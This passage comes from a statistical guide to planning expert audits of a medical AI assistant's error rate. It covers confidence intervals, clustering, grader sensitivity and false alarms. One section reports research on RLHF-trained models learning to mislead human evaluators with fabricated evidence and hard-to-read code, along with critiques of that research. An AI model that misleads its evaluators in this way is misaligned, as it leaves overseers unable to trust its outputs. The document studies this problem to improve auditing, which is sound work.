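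If the error rate is 1%, the formula gives 161 reviews, which cost $8,050. If the rate is 0.1%, it gives 1,609 reviews, which cost $80,450.

A single error known for certain disproves the claim that the assistant never makes consequential errors, but it gives very little information about how often they happen. If reviewers find exactly one error in 161 reviews, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.016% to 3.4%. With two million approved answers a month, that could mean anywhere from about 300 to about 68,000 wrong answers.

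Searching for a single error is a poor use of expert time. Hardly anyone believes that an assistant's error rate is exactly zero, and one confirmed user complaint would disprove that without any sample. If experts find no errors in 161 reviews, the error rate could still be as high as 1.8%.

### Measuring the error rate

To measure the rate itself, the auditor chooses how wide the confidence interval may be. In a large sample, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, and the standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n). Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to the desired half-width h and solving for n gives:

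n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ h²

For an error rate of 1%, p(1 − p) is 0.0099, and the calculation runs:

- to within half a percentage point: 3.8416 × 0.0099 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 1,520 reviews, or about $76,000
- to within a quarter of its value (0.25 points): 3.8416 × 0.0099 ÷ 0.0025² ≈ 6,100 reviews, or about $304,000

Halving the width of the interval quadruples the cost. How precise the estimate is, relative to the error rate, depends mostly on how many errors the physicians find. Measuring a rare error rate to within a quarter of its value requires finding about 61 errors, whatever the rate is. At a rate of 0.1%, physicians would have to read about 61,000 answers to find that many, which would cost more than $3 million. Comparing two assistants takes even more reviews, because both rates are uncertain.

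Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error one-tenth that size, takes about ten million random samples. At $50 per review, that would cost $500 million. On some maths problems, they reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on the kinds of question the model tended to get wrong. This was possible because they had a correct answer for every problem and could generate new variants at will. An auditor of free-form medical answers has neither advantage.

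### Which confidence interval to use

The formula above is good enough for planning, but the matching interval is unreliable when the audit finds few errors. It relies on the *normal approximation*, which assumes that the observed rate follows a bell curve centered on the true rate. If 100 reviews turn up one error, the interval runs from −0.95% to 2.95%, even though an error rate can't be negative. If they turn up none, the estimated standard error is zero and so is the width of the interval, which wrongly implies that the assistant's error rate is certain to be zero.

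Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations of language models. With 100 questions, the normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. That figure is an average over all possible accuracies, and the shortfall is much greater for rare errors. If the true error rate is 1% and the auditor reads 100 answers, the normal interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such samples contain no errors.

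The *Wilson interval* avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate error rate instead of from the observed one. It keeps every candidate that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. If x is the number of errors and z is 1.96, its ends are:

[x/n + z²/2n ± z√((x/n)(1 − x/n)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For one error in 100 reviews, the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. It extends further above 1% than below it because the rate can't be less than zero but could be much higher than 1%. The interval for the planned 1,520 reviews is also lopsided. If physicians find 15 errors, it runs from about 0.6% to 1.6%, rather than the symmetric 0.5% to 1.5%.

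The *exact* (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the true probabilities of each count instead of a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, because exact intervals are usually wider than they need to be. That is sensible advice for estimating a rate, but the exact limit is safer for certifying that a rate is below a margin. A one-sided Wilson limit would let an auditor exclude a 1% rate after only 268 clean reviews, and an assistant with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass that test 6.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The Bayesian calculation that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and requires 298 clean reviews, almost the same as the exact method.

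### When answers or sentences are related

All these numbers are too small if the answers come in related groups. The clustering correction given earlier, or *design effect*, is 1 + (m − 1) × r for groups of m answers with a correlation of r.

Suppose an auditor reads 20 answers from each of 50 users, and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 2.9, so the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 345 unrelated ones. Finding no errors would rule out error rates above about 0.9%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 unrelated answers.

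Grouping can still save money if it makes reviews much cheaper. In the earlier example of five answers per conversation, the design effect was 1.8, so the average review has to cost less than $28 for grouping to be cheaper overall than reviewing unrelated answers at $50 each. If the first answer in each conversation costs $50 to review, each of the other four has to cost less than about $22. That is plausible only if reading the background takes up more than half of the physician's time.

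Real design effects vary widely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports how much the standard error grew on three language-model tests after allowing for related questions. It grew by a factor of 1.10 on one reading test, 1.88 on maths questions translated into several languages, and 3.05 on another reading test with several questions per passage. Squaring these factors gives design effects of about 1.2, 3.5 and 9.3. On the last test, it therefore took about nine questions to provide as much information as one unrelated question.

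Miller's method estimates the correlation from the scores, so it doesn't work when reviewers find no errors, because every score is then the same and the calculated standard error is zero. An auditor who hopes to find no errors should draw one answer per user, or state an assumed correlation before the audit.

### A study of 12,999 sentences

Clustering and the choice of unit both matter in one of the largest expert reviews of medical AI output. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check 450 clinical notes, nearly all of which GPT-4 had written from consultation transcripts. Two doctors checked each note, for £5 per note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. A *hallucination* was a sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support, and an *omission* was a clinically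 relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. Errors were "major" if they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, which is close to the definition of a consequential error.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors | Major errors per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (0.65%) | 19 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (0.58%) | 64 |

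The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be added. Neither is the share of notes with an error, though a note is the closest equivalent to an answer. Major hallucinations affected 0.65% of sentences, but the average note had 29 sentences, so up to 19% of notes may have contained one. The true share is lower if some notes contained more than one.

The sentences were also far from independent. The team ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly reusing the same consultations while changing the instructions to the model. If all the notes came from the same 25 consultations, each consultation contributed about 520 sentences. Even a correlation of 0.01 between those sentences would give a design effect of about 6.2, so the 12,999 sentences would give only as much information as about 2,100 independent ones. The 95% interval for the hallucination rate would widen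 from 1.3–1.7% to about 1.0–2.1%.

The experiments also differed greatly. One, in which the model first extracted a list of facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Another tested notes written by clinicians, and a third started from a deliberately flawed note. The overall rate of 1.47% is therefore an average across the experiments and doesn't describe any one product. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company developing the note-writing software.

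Asgari and colleagues report that a series of changes to the instructions "eliminated major omissions completely", from 61 in one experiment to none in another. The fall is too large to be luck, but the second experiment had only 25 notes. If its roughly 2,755 transcript sentences were independent, the upper limit on major omissions would be 0.11% of sentences. The limit is 11.3% when counted by note, so up to one note in nine could still leave out something that matters to the patient's care.

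## How often experts miss errors and disagree

The sample sizes so far apply only to physicians who flag every consequential error and nothing else. Real physicians miss errors in AI-written answers, sometimes most of them, and two physicians who read the same answer often disagree about it. Published measurements of sensitivity and false alarms vary widely, partly because researchers used very different methods.

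### A study of 541 medical answers

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and split them into sections at the line breaks. The prompts for 140 of the answers included an instruction to add a factual error. Twenty first-pass graders (eight medical experts, six students training for medical professions, and six AI researchers) then marked the sections they thought contained errors.

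Pairs of graders agreed on 85% of the sections they had both read, but chance alone would have produced most of that agreement because graders flagged about 10% of sections. *Krippendorff's alpha*, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that works with any number of graders, was only about 0.15. When one grader flagged a section, another grader who read it also flagged it only about 23% of the time.

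Low agreement doesn't show which grader was right, so Cecil and Freedman recruited general practitioners who hadn't done the first grading to re-examine 834 sections. The first graders had disagreed about 402 of these. An automated judge (GPT-5, instructed to look for factual errors) had flagged another 389 that no grader had flagged. Most of the remaining 43 came from answers with a deliberately inserted error that neither the graders nor GPT-5 had found. The general practitioners found errors in 692 sections and no errors in 120, and disagreed with one another about the other 22.

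The first-pass graders found only 21% of the errors, taking the general practitioners' verdicts as correct. The AI researchers found 37%, the students 22% and the medical experts 12%. The medical experts may have found the fewest because they could rely on memory, while the researchers and students had to look up at least one source per answer. The groups also read different sections, so their rates are not directly comparable.

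Neither 12% nor 21% is a direct estimate of how many consequential errors an expert would find in an audit. Most of the first-pass graders were not clinicians, and the general practitioners saw only sections that were already disputed or suspect. Any errors in the other sections are missing from the count, which makes the graders look better than they were. Other features of the study make them look worse. The general practitioners counted false citations, which the first-pass graders had been told they could skip, and errors "too minor to matter". They judged an error serious enough to hinder the patient in only 35% of their initial verdicts. The earlier reviewers' comments may also have persuaded them. In 22% of their initial verdicts they saw no error, but they changed their minds in about a third of those cases after reading the comments.

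The general practitioners did not agree much better among themselves. Two of them judged each of 114 sections and agreed on 81%, but alpha was only 0.05. Both found an error in 90 sections and both found none in two, so when one found no error, the other nearly always found one. Almost every section in this pool looked suspicious to someone, so these figures don't show how often physicians would agree about ordinary answers.

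False alarms were less common. The general practitioners upheld 87% of the first-pass graders' flags. Together with the other figures, this implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 2% per section. The average answer had about four sections that made factual claims, so if false alarms were independent, about 8% of flawless answers of that length would receive at least one. Asking for a single verdict on the whole answer would probably reduce false alarms but miss more errors. The graders also rated each answer as a whole, and most of the longer answers with a perfect average rating had at least one section that the study ultimately counted as wrong.

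Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on MedExpert, an older set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and mental health that other experts had already checked. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that those experts had passed, and new medical experts found errors in 51 of them. The new experts also reviewed 59 sections where the original experts had recorded an error but GPT-5 had not, and they agreed with the original experts on only 32. Some of the disagreement arose because the original task focused on potential clinical harm, while the new review used a broader definition of an error.

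### Tests with known errors

Researchers can measure sensitivity more directly by planting errors in documents and counting how many a grader finds. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, gave 12 radiologists 100 Chinese emergency reports, half of which contained a total of 64 planted errors. On average the radiologists found 65% of the errors, with large differences by experience:

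| Radiologists (four in each group) | Average share of errors found | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | 81% | 72% and 94% |
| Attending | 68% | 66% and 70% |
| Resident | 45% | 36% and 53% |

Each radiologist also raised between two and eight false alarms per 100 documents. Since only half of the documents were error-free, the false-alarm rate on those could be up to twice as high. Kappa for agreement between pairs of readers ranged from 0.02 to 0.66.

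An audit of medical advice could be easier or harder than this test. The radiologists took two to three minutes per report, compared with 20 minutes per answer in the running example. But many of the planted errors, such as a left hand that became a right hand in the conclusion, were visible from the report alone, whereas a physician can't recognise a wrong dose without knowing or looking up the right one. Half of the reports contained errors, which regularly reminded the readers to stay alert, and a physician who expects one bad answer in a hundred may read less carefully. In a smaller test by Shen and colleagues, which used reports from other hospitals that had failed quality control, a resident found 62% of the errors and an attending radiologist found 72%.

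A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues is closer to an audit of a medical assistant. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each reply before sending it. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a sensitivity of 25% to 35%. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Four errors are too few for a precise estimate. The physicians were also answering messages rather than auditing them, so some may have noticed a flaw and decided to leave it. Auditors told to look for errors would probably catch more.

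Experts outside medicine also miss errors, even when warned that the system could be wrong. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) gave this warning to 12 people with teaching experience and showed them an AI system's scores for teaching videos, some of which the researchers had falsified by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts' ratings separated falsified scores from correct ones with an *AUC* of 0.77, meaning they would rate a randomly chosen falsified score lower than a randomly chosen correct one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had already removed falsified scores that experts couldn't check from the video.

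Physicians catch errors much more reliably when the errors are conspicuous. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Garbled transcription is usually easier to notice than wrong advice in fluent prose.

The running example's sensitivity of 70% is therefore reasonable for experienced physicians who know they are looking for errors, but it could be much too high for physicians who read as quickly as they answer their own messages. Until auditors have measured their own graders' sensitivity, they should calculate every sample size at both 70% and 30%. The example's false-alarm rate of 2% is at the low end of the evidence, so 5% or 8% is also worth trying.

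### What hospital case reviews show about consistency

Hospitals have asked physicians to judge one another's work for decades, usually by reading the records of patients who died and deciding whether better care would have saved them. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) analysed 653 reviews by 22 British physicians, covering 191 deaths, and 383 reviews by 13 American physicians, covering 111 deaths. All the reviewers had at least a day's training.

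They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. Reliability is 1 if every reviewer rates each case identically and 0 if the ratings are pure noise. A single review had a reliability of 0.27 in Britain and 0.23 in the United States, and the researchers note that nearly all earlier studies found values of about 0.2 to 0.3. Averaging several independent reviews of the same case raises reliability according to this formula:

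reliability of k reviews = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r, the reliability of one review, is 0.25, two reviews together have a reliability of 0.40, three have 0.50 and twelve have 0.80. At $50 per review, reaching 0.80 would cost $600 per answer. An auditor needs that much reliability only to judge a particular answer, because an estimate of the overall error rate also averages over many answers.

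Noise also made preventable deaths look far more common than they were by the reviewers' collective standard. In the British data, reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in 9% of individual reviews. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the effects of inconsistent reviewers, the share fell below 1%. The reason is the same as in the running example, where false alarms outnumber real errors because sound answers are much more common. An auditor therefore has to correct the count of flags before treating it as an error rate.

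Reviewers are more consistent about whether something went wrong than about whether it was preventable. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, asked a Dutch hospital committee to re-examine 50 records it had judged some years before, without access to its earlier verdicts. The committee found 25 adverse events (unintended harm caused by medical care) the first time and 28 the second, with 22 in common, for a kappa of 0.64. Kappa was only 0.32 for whether the events were preventable.

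A single specialist read each record and presented it to the committee. When a different specialist presented the record the second time, kappa was 0.66 for the presence of an adverse event but 0.03 for preventability. When the same specialist presented it both times, kappa was 0.61 and 0.64, respectively. This suggests that verdicts on preventability depended heavily on who presented the case, although the subgroups were very small and the 95% interval for the 0.03 estimate extends to 0.55.

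Physicians make a similar judgement when they decide whether an error in a chatbot's answer is consequential, because they have to imagine what the user would do next. An audit form should therefore have separate questions for what is wrong with the answer and how much harm the error could cause. If physicians agree on the mistake but not on the harm, the auditor can apply one severity rule to all their findings.

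### Why experts disagree

Experts give conflicting verdicts because one of them overlooked something, because they have different thresholds for harm, or because they disagree about the right advice. More time, a better rubric (the written grading instructions) and more graders affect each of these differently:

| Cause | More time | A better rubric | More graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Helps if graders use it to check facts | Helps if it lists what to check | Help if they overlook different errors |
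| Different thresholds for harm | Helps little | Is the main remedy | Average the thresholds, which may still be wrong |
| Real dispute about the right answer | Helps only if better evidence exists | Can impose a rule but not settle the question | Reveal the dispute but can't resolve it |

Cecil and Freedman's grading guidelines include an example of an easily overlooked error. A chatbot lists how long to freeze pork to kill a parasite, and the times get longer as the temperature falls. Anyone who stops to think can see that this is backwards, but a hurried reader could easily accept three neat lines of numbers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators of AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten experts set out to check whether an AI system's citations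 were correct. Grading instructions should require graders to look up doses and other checkable facts, because extra time will not help if they use it to reread fluent prose.

Omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements because, as *For the record* points out, the reader has to notice something that isn't there. This matters a lot for medical audits, since omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Reviewers could instead check each answer against a list of the points it must include, but someone would have to write that list for each question.

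Adding graders catches more errors only to the extent that the graders miss different ones. The radiology study gives some reason for optimism, because the two readers with a kappa of 0.02 each found about two-thirds of the planted errors, which is consistent with their missing errors almost independently. But several physicians are likely to miss the same error if detecting it requires rare knowledge.

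Showing graders the assistant's own explanation could make them miss more errors. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users accepted more wrong answers when they could read the model's reasoning or a justification. Explanations that argued both for and against the answer produced the least misplaced trust. The participants were ordinary users, so the effect on experts may be smaller. Still, an auditor who uses AI-written explanations to save time should at least ask for arguments on both sides.

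Graders who see the same mistake may have different thresholds for counting it as an error. In the MedExpert answers, one false claim was about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus, and another was about how much bleeding is normal afterwards. Most physicians would probably call the claim about bleeding more dangerous, but they could reasonably differ on whether the one about stirrups counts at all. A rubric with worked examples can settle this by specifying which mistakes count. Discussion alone seems to help little. Klein and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hofer and colleagues in which discussion between reviewers raised kappa only from 0.36 to 0.40.

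Making graders equally strict would remove only a small part of their disagreement. In the hospital reviews, consistently strict or lenient reviewers accounted for 14% of the variation on the five-point preventability scale in Britain and 17% in the United States. Differences between cases and between reviewers left 58% and 60% unexplained. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes only 2.4% of the variation in physicians' grades on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, to the physician, 15.8% to the rubric item and 81.8% to the case. A rubric therefore has to address specific medical situations.

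Some disputes are about facts. For example, reliable medical sources differ on whether flu viruses survive on surfaces for up to 24 or 48 hours. Other apparent disputes arise because the question leaves out something the physician needs to know. The HealthBench analysis found that missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. Giving graders the whole conversation is therefore an easy improvement, but it won't produce consensus, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

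Adding graders can make the result worse if most experts are wrong. An answer is *contested* if it is right by the gold standard but most experts would flag it, perhaps because it follows a new guideline that few of them have read. If 60% of physicians would flag such an answer, a majority vote of three wrongly rejects it 65% of the time, and a vote of eleven 75% of the time. Correcting this requires better evidence about the right answer.

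### Whether training makes errors harder to see

Sensitivity may also change as the developer trains the assistant. In their 2024 experiment with small language models, Wen and colleagues also measured how often people accepted wrong output before and after training. Subtracting those acceptance rates from 100% gives the evaluators' sensitivity:

| Task and training signal | Sensitivity before training | Sensitivity after training |
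|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, signal specific to the task | 59% | 35% |
| Reading questions, general preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

The comparison covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the fall does not come from a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators did not put in less effort either. On the programming task, they took slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's output. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that were harder to read. However, the evaluators worked under time limits, and they were 35 freelancers (many of them teachers, writers or students) and ten engineering and computing students.

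Later work has cast doubt on the size of the effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found serious faults in the training. On the reading task, the software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being correct. Their full account on ICLR Blogposts describes repeating one of the three set-ups with a newer model and complete stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness.

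This replication weakens the 2024 result without refuting it. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they retested only one set-up. Accuracy improved greatly when they restored the missing text while keeping the newer model and their other changes. But even with the text still missing, they didn't find the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so the faults in the text can't be the whole explanation. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that many companies also shorten their training text and that real evaluators often lack time to check long sources. The critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

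The tests with physicians and radiologists measured sensitivity at a single point, so they can't show whether it falls as training continues. If it does, an audit could show progress where there is none. Suppose an assistant's error rate stays at 1% while training lowers physicians' sensitivity from 70% to 52%, as in the programming task. In a sample of 1,000 answers, physicians would find on average about 5 real errors instead of 7, and the auditor might conclude that the assistant had improved by a quarter. Even if the error rate rose to 1.35%, physicians would still find only about 7 errors on average.

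An auditor who compares successive versions should therefore measure sensitivity again for each one. Errors that researchers plant by hand may not be enough, because they don't become more persuasive when the assistant does. A better test would include real errors from the new version. The auditor would have to find these by a slower, more thorough method, such as having specialists check every claim in a small sample against published sources.

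## How grading mistakes change the number of reviews

Physicians miss some wrong answers and flag some correct ones, so the share of answers they flag can be far above or below the error rate. In the running example, an auditor needs 161 reviews to show that the assistant makes any consequential errors if the physicians grade perfectly, and about 2,900 if they make mistakes at realistic rates. The number rises to more than 12,000 if the auditor also has to measure how often the physicians flag correct answers.

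### The share of answers that physicians flag

Let s be the graders' sensitivity and f their false-alarm rate. A physician can flag an answer because it contains an error and the physician notices it, which has probability s × p. The physician can also flag an answer that contains no error, which has probability f × (1 − p). The flagged share, q, is the sum:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

In the running example, physicians correctly flag 0.70% of answers (0.70 × 0.01) and wrongly flag 1.98% (0.02 × 0.99), for a total of 2.68%. Only about 26% of the flagged answers contain real errors (0.70 ÷ 2.68). If the assistant made no errors, physicians would still flag 2.00% of its answers, so the audit has to detect a difference of 0.68 percentage points.

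With these graders, the share of answers flagged is higher than the true error rate when that rate is below 6.25%, because false alarms outnumber missed errors. Above 6.25%, missed errors outnumber false alarms, so the flagged share is too low.

### Recovering the error rate from the flags

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for use in disease screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by rearranging the flagged-share equation. Since q = f + p × (s − f),

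p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the running example, this gives 0.0068 ÷ 0.68 = 0.01, the true error rate. The formula fails if s equals f, because graders then flag right and wrong answers at the same rate, and their flags provide no information about errors.

The correction is only as accurate as the values of s and f. Edwards and colleagues apply it to results from a rapid HIV test, on which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a false positive for one of 32 uninfected women, a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%. If none of the 32 had tested positive, it would have been 5.7%, and if two had, about −1%.

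A negative estimate means the observed share of positives is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate. Edwards and colleagues attribute such results to wrong assumptions about the test, but chance can also produce them. In the running example, about 7% of audits with 1,000 reviews would give a negative estimate of the error rate even if the auditor knew s and f exactly.

Dividing by s − f also magnifies the sampling error. The standard error of the corrected rate is:

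√(q(1 − q) ÷ n) ÷ (s − f)

With 1,000 reviews, the standard error is 0.75 percentage points, so an estimate of 1% has a 95% interval from about −0.5% to 2.5%. Measuring the rate to within half a percentage point takes about 8,670 reviews, compared with 1,520 if graders made no mistakes.

### Missed errors without false alarms

Suppose graders miss errors but never flag a sound answer. The flagged share is then s × p, which is 0.7% in the running example. Missed errors make the assistant look better than it is, but they can't make a flawless assistant look faulty. A single flag still proves that an error exists, and the required number of reviews rises roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ s:

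| Sensitivity | Reviews for an 80% chance of finding an error, if the error rate is 1% | Clean reviews needed to rule out an error rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 161 | 299 |
| 70% | 230 | 427 |
| 30% | 536 | 998 |

An auditor who reads 299 clean reviews and assumes that the physicians missed nothing will set the upper limit on the error rate too low, at 1%. The correct limit is 1.4% if the physicians catch 70% of errors and 3.3% if they catch 30%.

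### How false alarms multiply the reviews

Once graders raise false alarms, one flag proves nothing, and the auditor has to show that there are more flags than false alarms alone would produce. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a problem with a flawless assistant and wants 80% power to detect an error rate of 1%. If the auditor knows the false-alarm rate exactly, the required number of reviews is:

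n = [(1.645 × √(f(1 − f)) + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) ÷ (q − f)]²

The first product allows for chance variation in the flags on a flawless assistant, and the second for variation when the error rate is 1%. The calculation runs:

- 1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.1615 ≈ 0.366
- 0.366 ÷ 0.0068 ≈ 53.9
- 53.9² ≈ 2,900 reviews, or about $145,000

This is 18 times the 161 reviews that perfect graders would need. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% lowers the requirement to about 1,560 reviews, while raising sensitivity from 70% to 90% lowers it only to about 1,780. Having a second expert confirm each flag is one way to reduce false alarms.

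False alarms also make it harder for a good assistant to pass. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a margin on the error rate into a margin on the flagged share. The method was developed for automated judges, but it applies to any grader with a known sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f. An assistant whose error rate is exactly at the margin M has a flagged share of f + M × (s − f). For a margin of 2%, this is 3.36%, and an assistant passes if its flagged share is clearly lower. The assistant in the running example has a flagged share of 2.68% and needs about 4,040 reviews for an 80% chance of passing, compared with nearly 1,000 under perfect grading.

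### When the false-alarm rate has to be measured

An auditor seldom knows the false-alarm rate exactly. The direct way to measure it is to have the same physicians grade answers already known to be correct, mixed in with the live answers so that they can't tell which is which. The audit then compares two flagged shares, each with its own sampling error, and the number of reviews of *each* kind is:

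n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [f(1 − f) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − f)²

In the running example, this is 6.18 × 0.0457 ÷ 0.0000462, or about 6,100. The audit needs 6,100 reviews of live answers and 6,100 of known-correct ones, which together cost about $610,000.

The next table shows how many reviews are needed when graders have lower sensitivity and higher false-alarm rates, at levels that published tests make plausible. The true error rate is still 1%.

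| False-alarm rate | Known exactly, sensitivity 70% | Known exactly, sensitivity 30% | Measured, sensitivity 70% (each kind) | Measured, sensitivity 30% (each kind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 890 | 4,200 | 2,100 | 9,100 |
| 2% | 2,900 | 16,000 | 6,100 | 33,000 |
| 5% | 7,200 | 48,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 |
| 8% | 12,000 | 95,000 | 25,000 | 190,000 |

In the worst case, the audit would cost about $19 million to establish that the error rate isn't zero.

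When errors are rare, the auditor should spend most of the validation budget on known-correct answers. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate when s and f are themselves estimates, from m known-wrong and r known-correct answers:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + p² × s(1 − s)/m + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/r] ÷ (s − f)²

The sensitivity term is multiplied by p², which is 0.0001 at an error rate of 1%, while the false-alarm term is multiplied by almost 1. With 100 known-wrong and 500 known-correct answers, uncertainty about false alarms adds about 180 times as much variance as uncertainty about sensitivity. Uncertainty about false alarms also adds more variance in the HIV example, where the 32 uninfected women account for about four-fifths of the total.

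Feng and colleagues add similar terms to their test, which makes it stricter when the validation set is small. They call the resulting loss of power the "oracle gap", because knowing s and f exactly would avoid it. In the running example, with 4,040 answers and a 2% margin, the assistant passes the audit 80% of the time if the auditor knows s and f. If the auditor estimates them from 100 known-wrong and 1,000 known-correct answers, the highest share of answers that can be flagged in a passing audit falls from about 2.9% to 2.5%, and the assistant passes only about 36% of the time.

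### Where known-correct answers could come from

The most representative source is a random sample of live answers that specialists check against published evidence until they have settled each one. But this also reveals the error rate in the sample directly, which raises the question of whether the ordinary reviews add anything. Feng and colleagues work out when a very large set of imperfect grades gives a more powerful test than the settled sample alone. The condition is:

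(s − f)² > [M² × s(1 − s)/p + (1 − M)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − p)] ÷ [p(1 − p)]

With a 2% margin, the left side is 0.46 in the running example and the right side is 2.8, so the condition fails by a factor of six. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare, but that imprecision is unlikely to close such a large gap. An auditor who can afford to settle a random sample should estimate the error rate from it and spend any extra money on enlarging it.

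Specialists can also leave errors in the "known-correct" set. If they remove only half the errors from a sample of live answers, 0.5% of the supposedly correct answers are wrong. Physicians then flag 2.34% of the set, and the audit estimates the error rate at 0.5% instead of the true 1%.

Exam questions with answer keys and replies copied from medical references are cheaper, but physicians probably raise fewer false alarms on them than on real users' messy questions. An auditor could instead use live answers that several physicians have all passed, but this selects answers that physicians rarely flag and removes contested ones.

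Suppose physicians flag 2% of ordinary sound answers, and 1% of live answers are contested, meaning 60% of physicians would flag them. If the assistant makes no errors, physicians still flag 2.58% of its live answers (0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 60%). If the validation set has no contested answers, the auditor subtracts only 2% and gets a corrected error rate of 0.85%.

A validation set with a different mix of topics from real traffic can bias the estimate in the other direction. If the false-alarm rate is 1% for questions about colds and 4% for questions about drug interactions, it is 2% in traffic where a third of the questions concern interactions and the rest concern colds. A validation set split evenly between the two topics gives 2.5%. Using 2.5%, the auditor would estimate the running example's error rate at about 0.27% instead of 1%. When sensitivity and specificity differ between groups,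 Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating them separately for each group. Here, that means correcting each topic with its own false-alarm rate, which requires enough known-correct answers on every topic.

The same team of physicians also has to grade both the known-correct answers and the live ones. In the radiology test by Shen, Wu and colleagues, individual radiologists raised between two and eight false alarms per 100 reports. With two different teams, the difference in their false-alarm rates could easily exceed the 0.68 points that the audit is meant to detect.

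### The limit that more reviews cannot remove

Even unlimited reviews can't separate errors from false alarms if the false-alarm rate is too uncertain. Suppose an auditor has read so many answers that the flagged share is known to be exactly 2.68%, and sensitivity is known to be 70%. The estimated error rate still depends on the assumed false-alarm rate:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated error rate |
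|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.4% |
| 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 2.5% | 0.27% |
| 2.68% | 0 |
| 3.0% | Impossible (negative) |

If the false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.68%, the flags are consistent with an assistant that makes no errors. The distance from the true false-alarm rate to that point is the gap between the flagged shares:

q − f = p × (s − f)

If an auditor knows the false-alarm rate only to within a range wider than this (0.68 percentage points in the running example), they can't reliably distinguish a 1% error rate from zero, however many answers the physicians review. For a 0.1% error rate, the range would have to be narrower than 0.068 percentage points.

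A larger audit reduces sampling error but not the *bias* caused by a mistaken false-alarm rate, so it makes the auditor more confident in the wrong result. Suppose an assistant makes no errors and physicians flag 2.5% of its answers, but the auditor believes their false-alarm rate is 2%. The audit will wrongly report a problem about 32% of the time with 1,000 reviews, about 60% of the time with 2,900, and almost always with 29,000.

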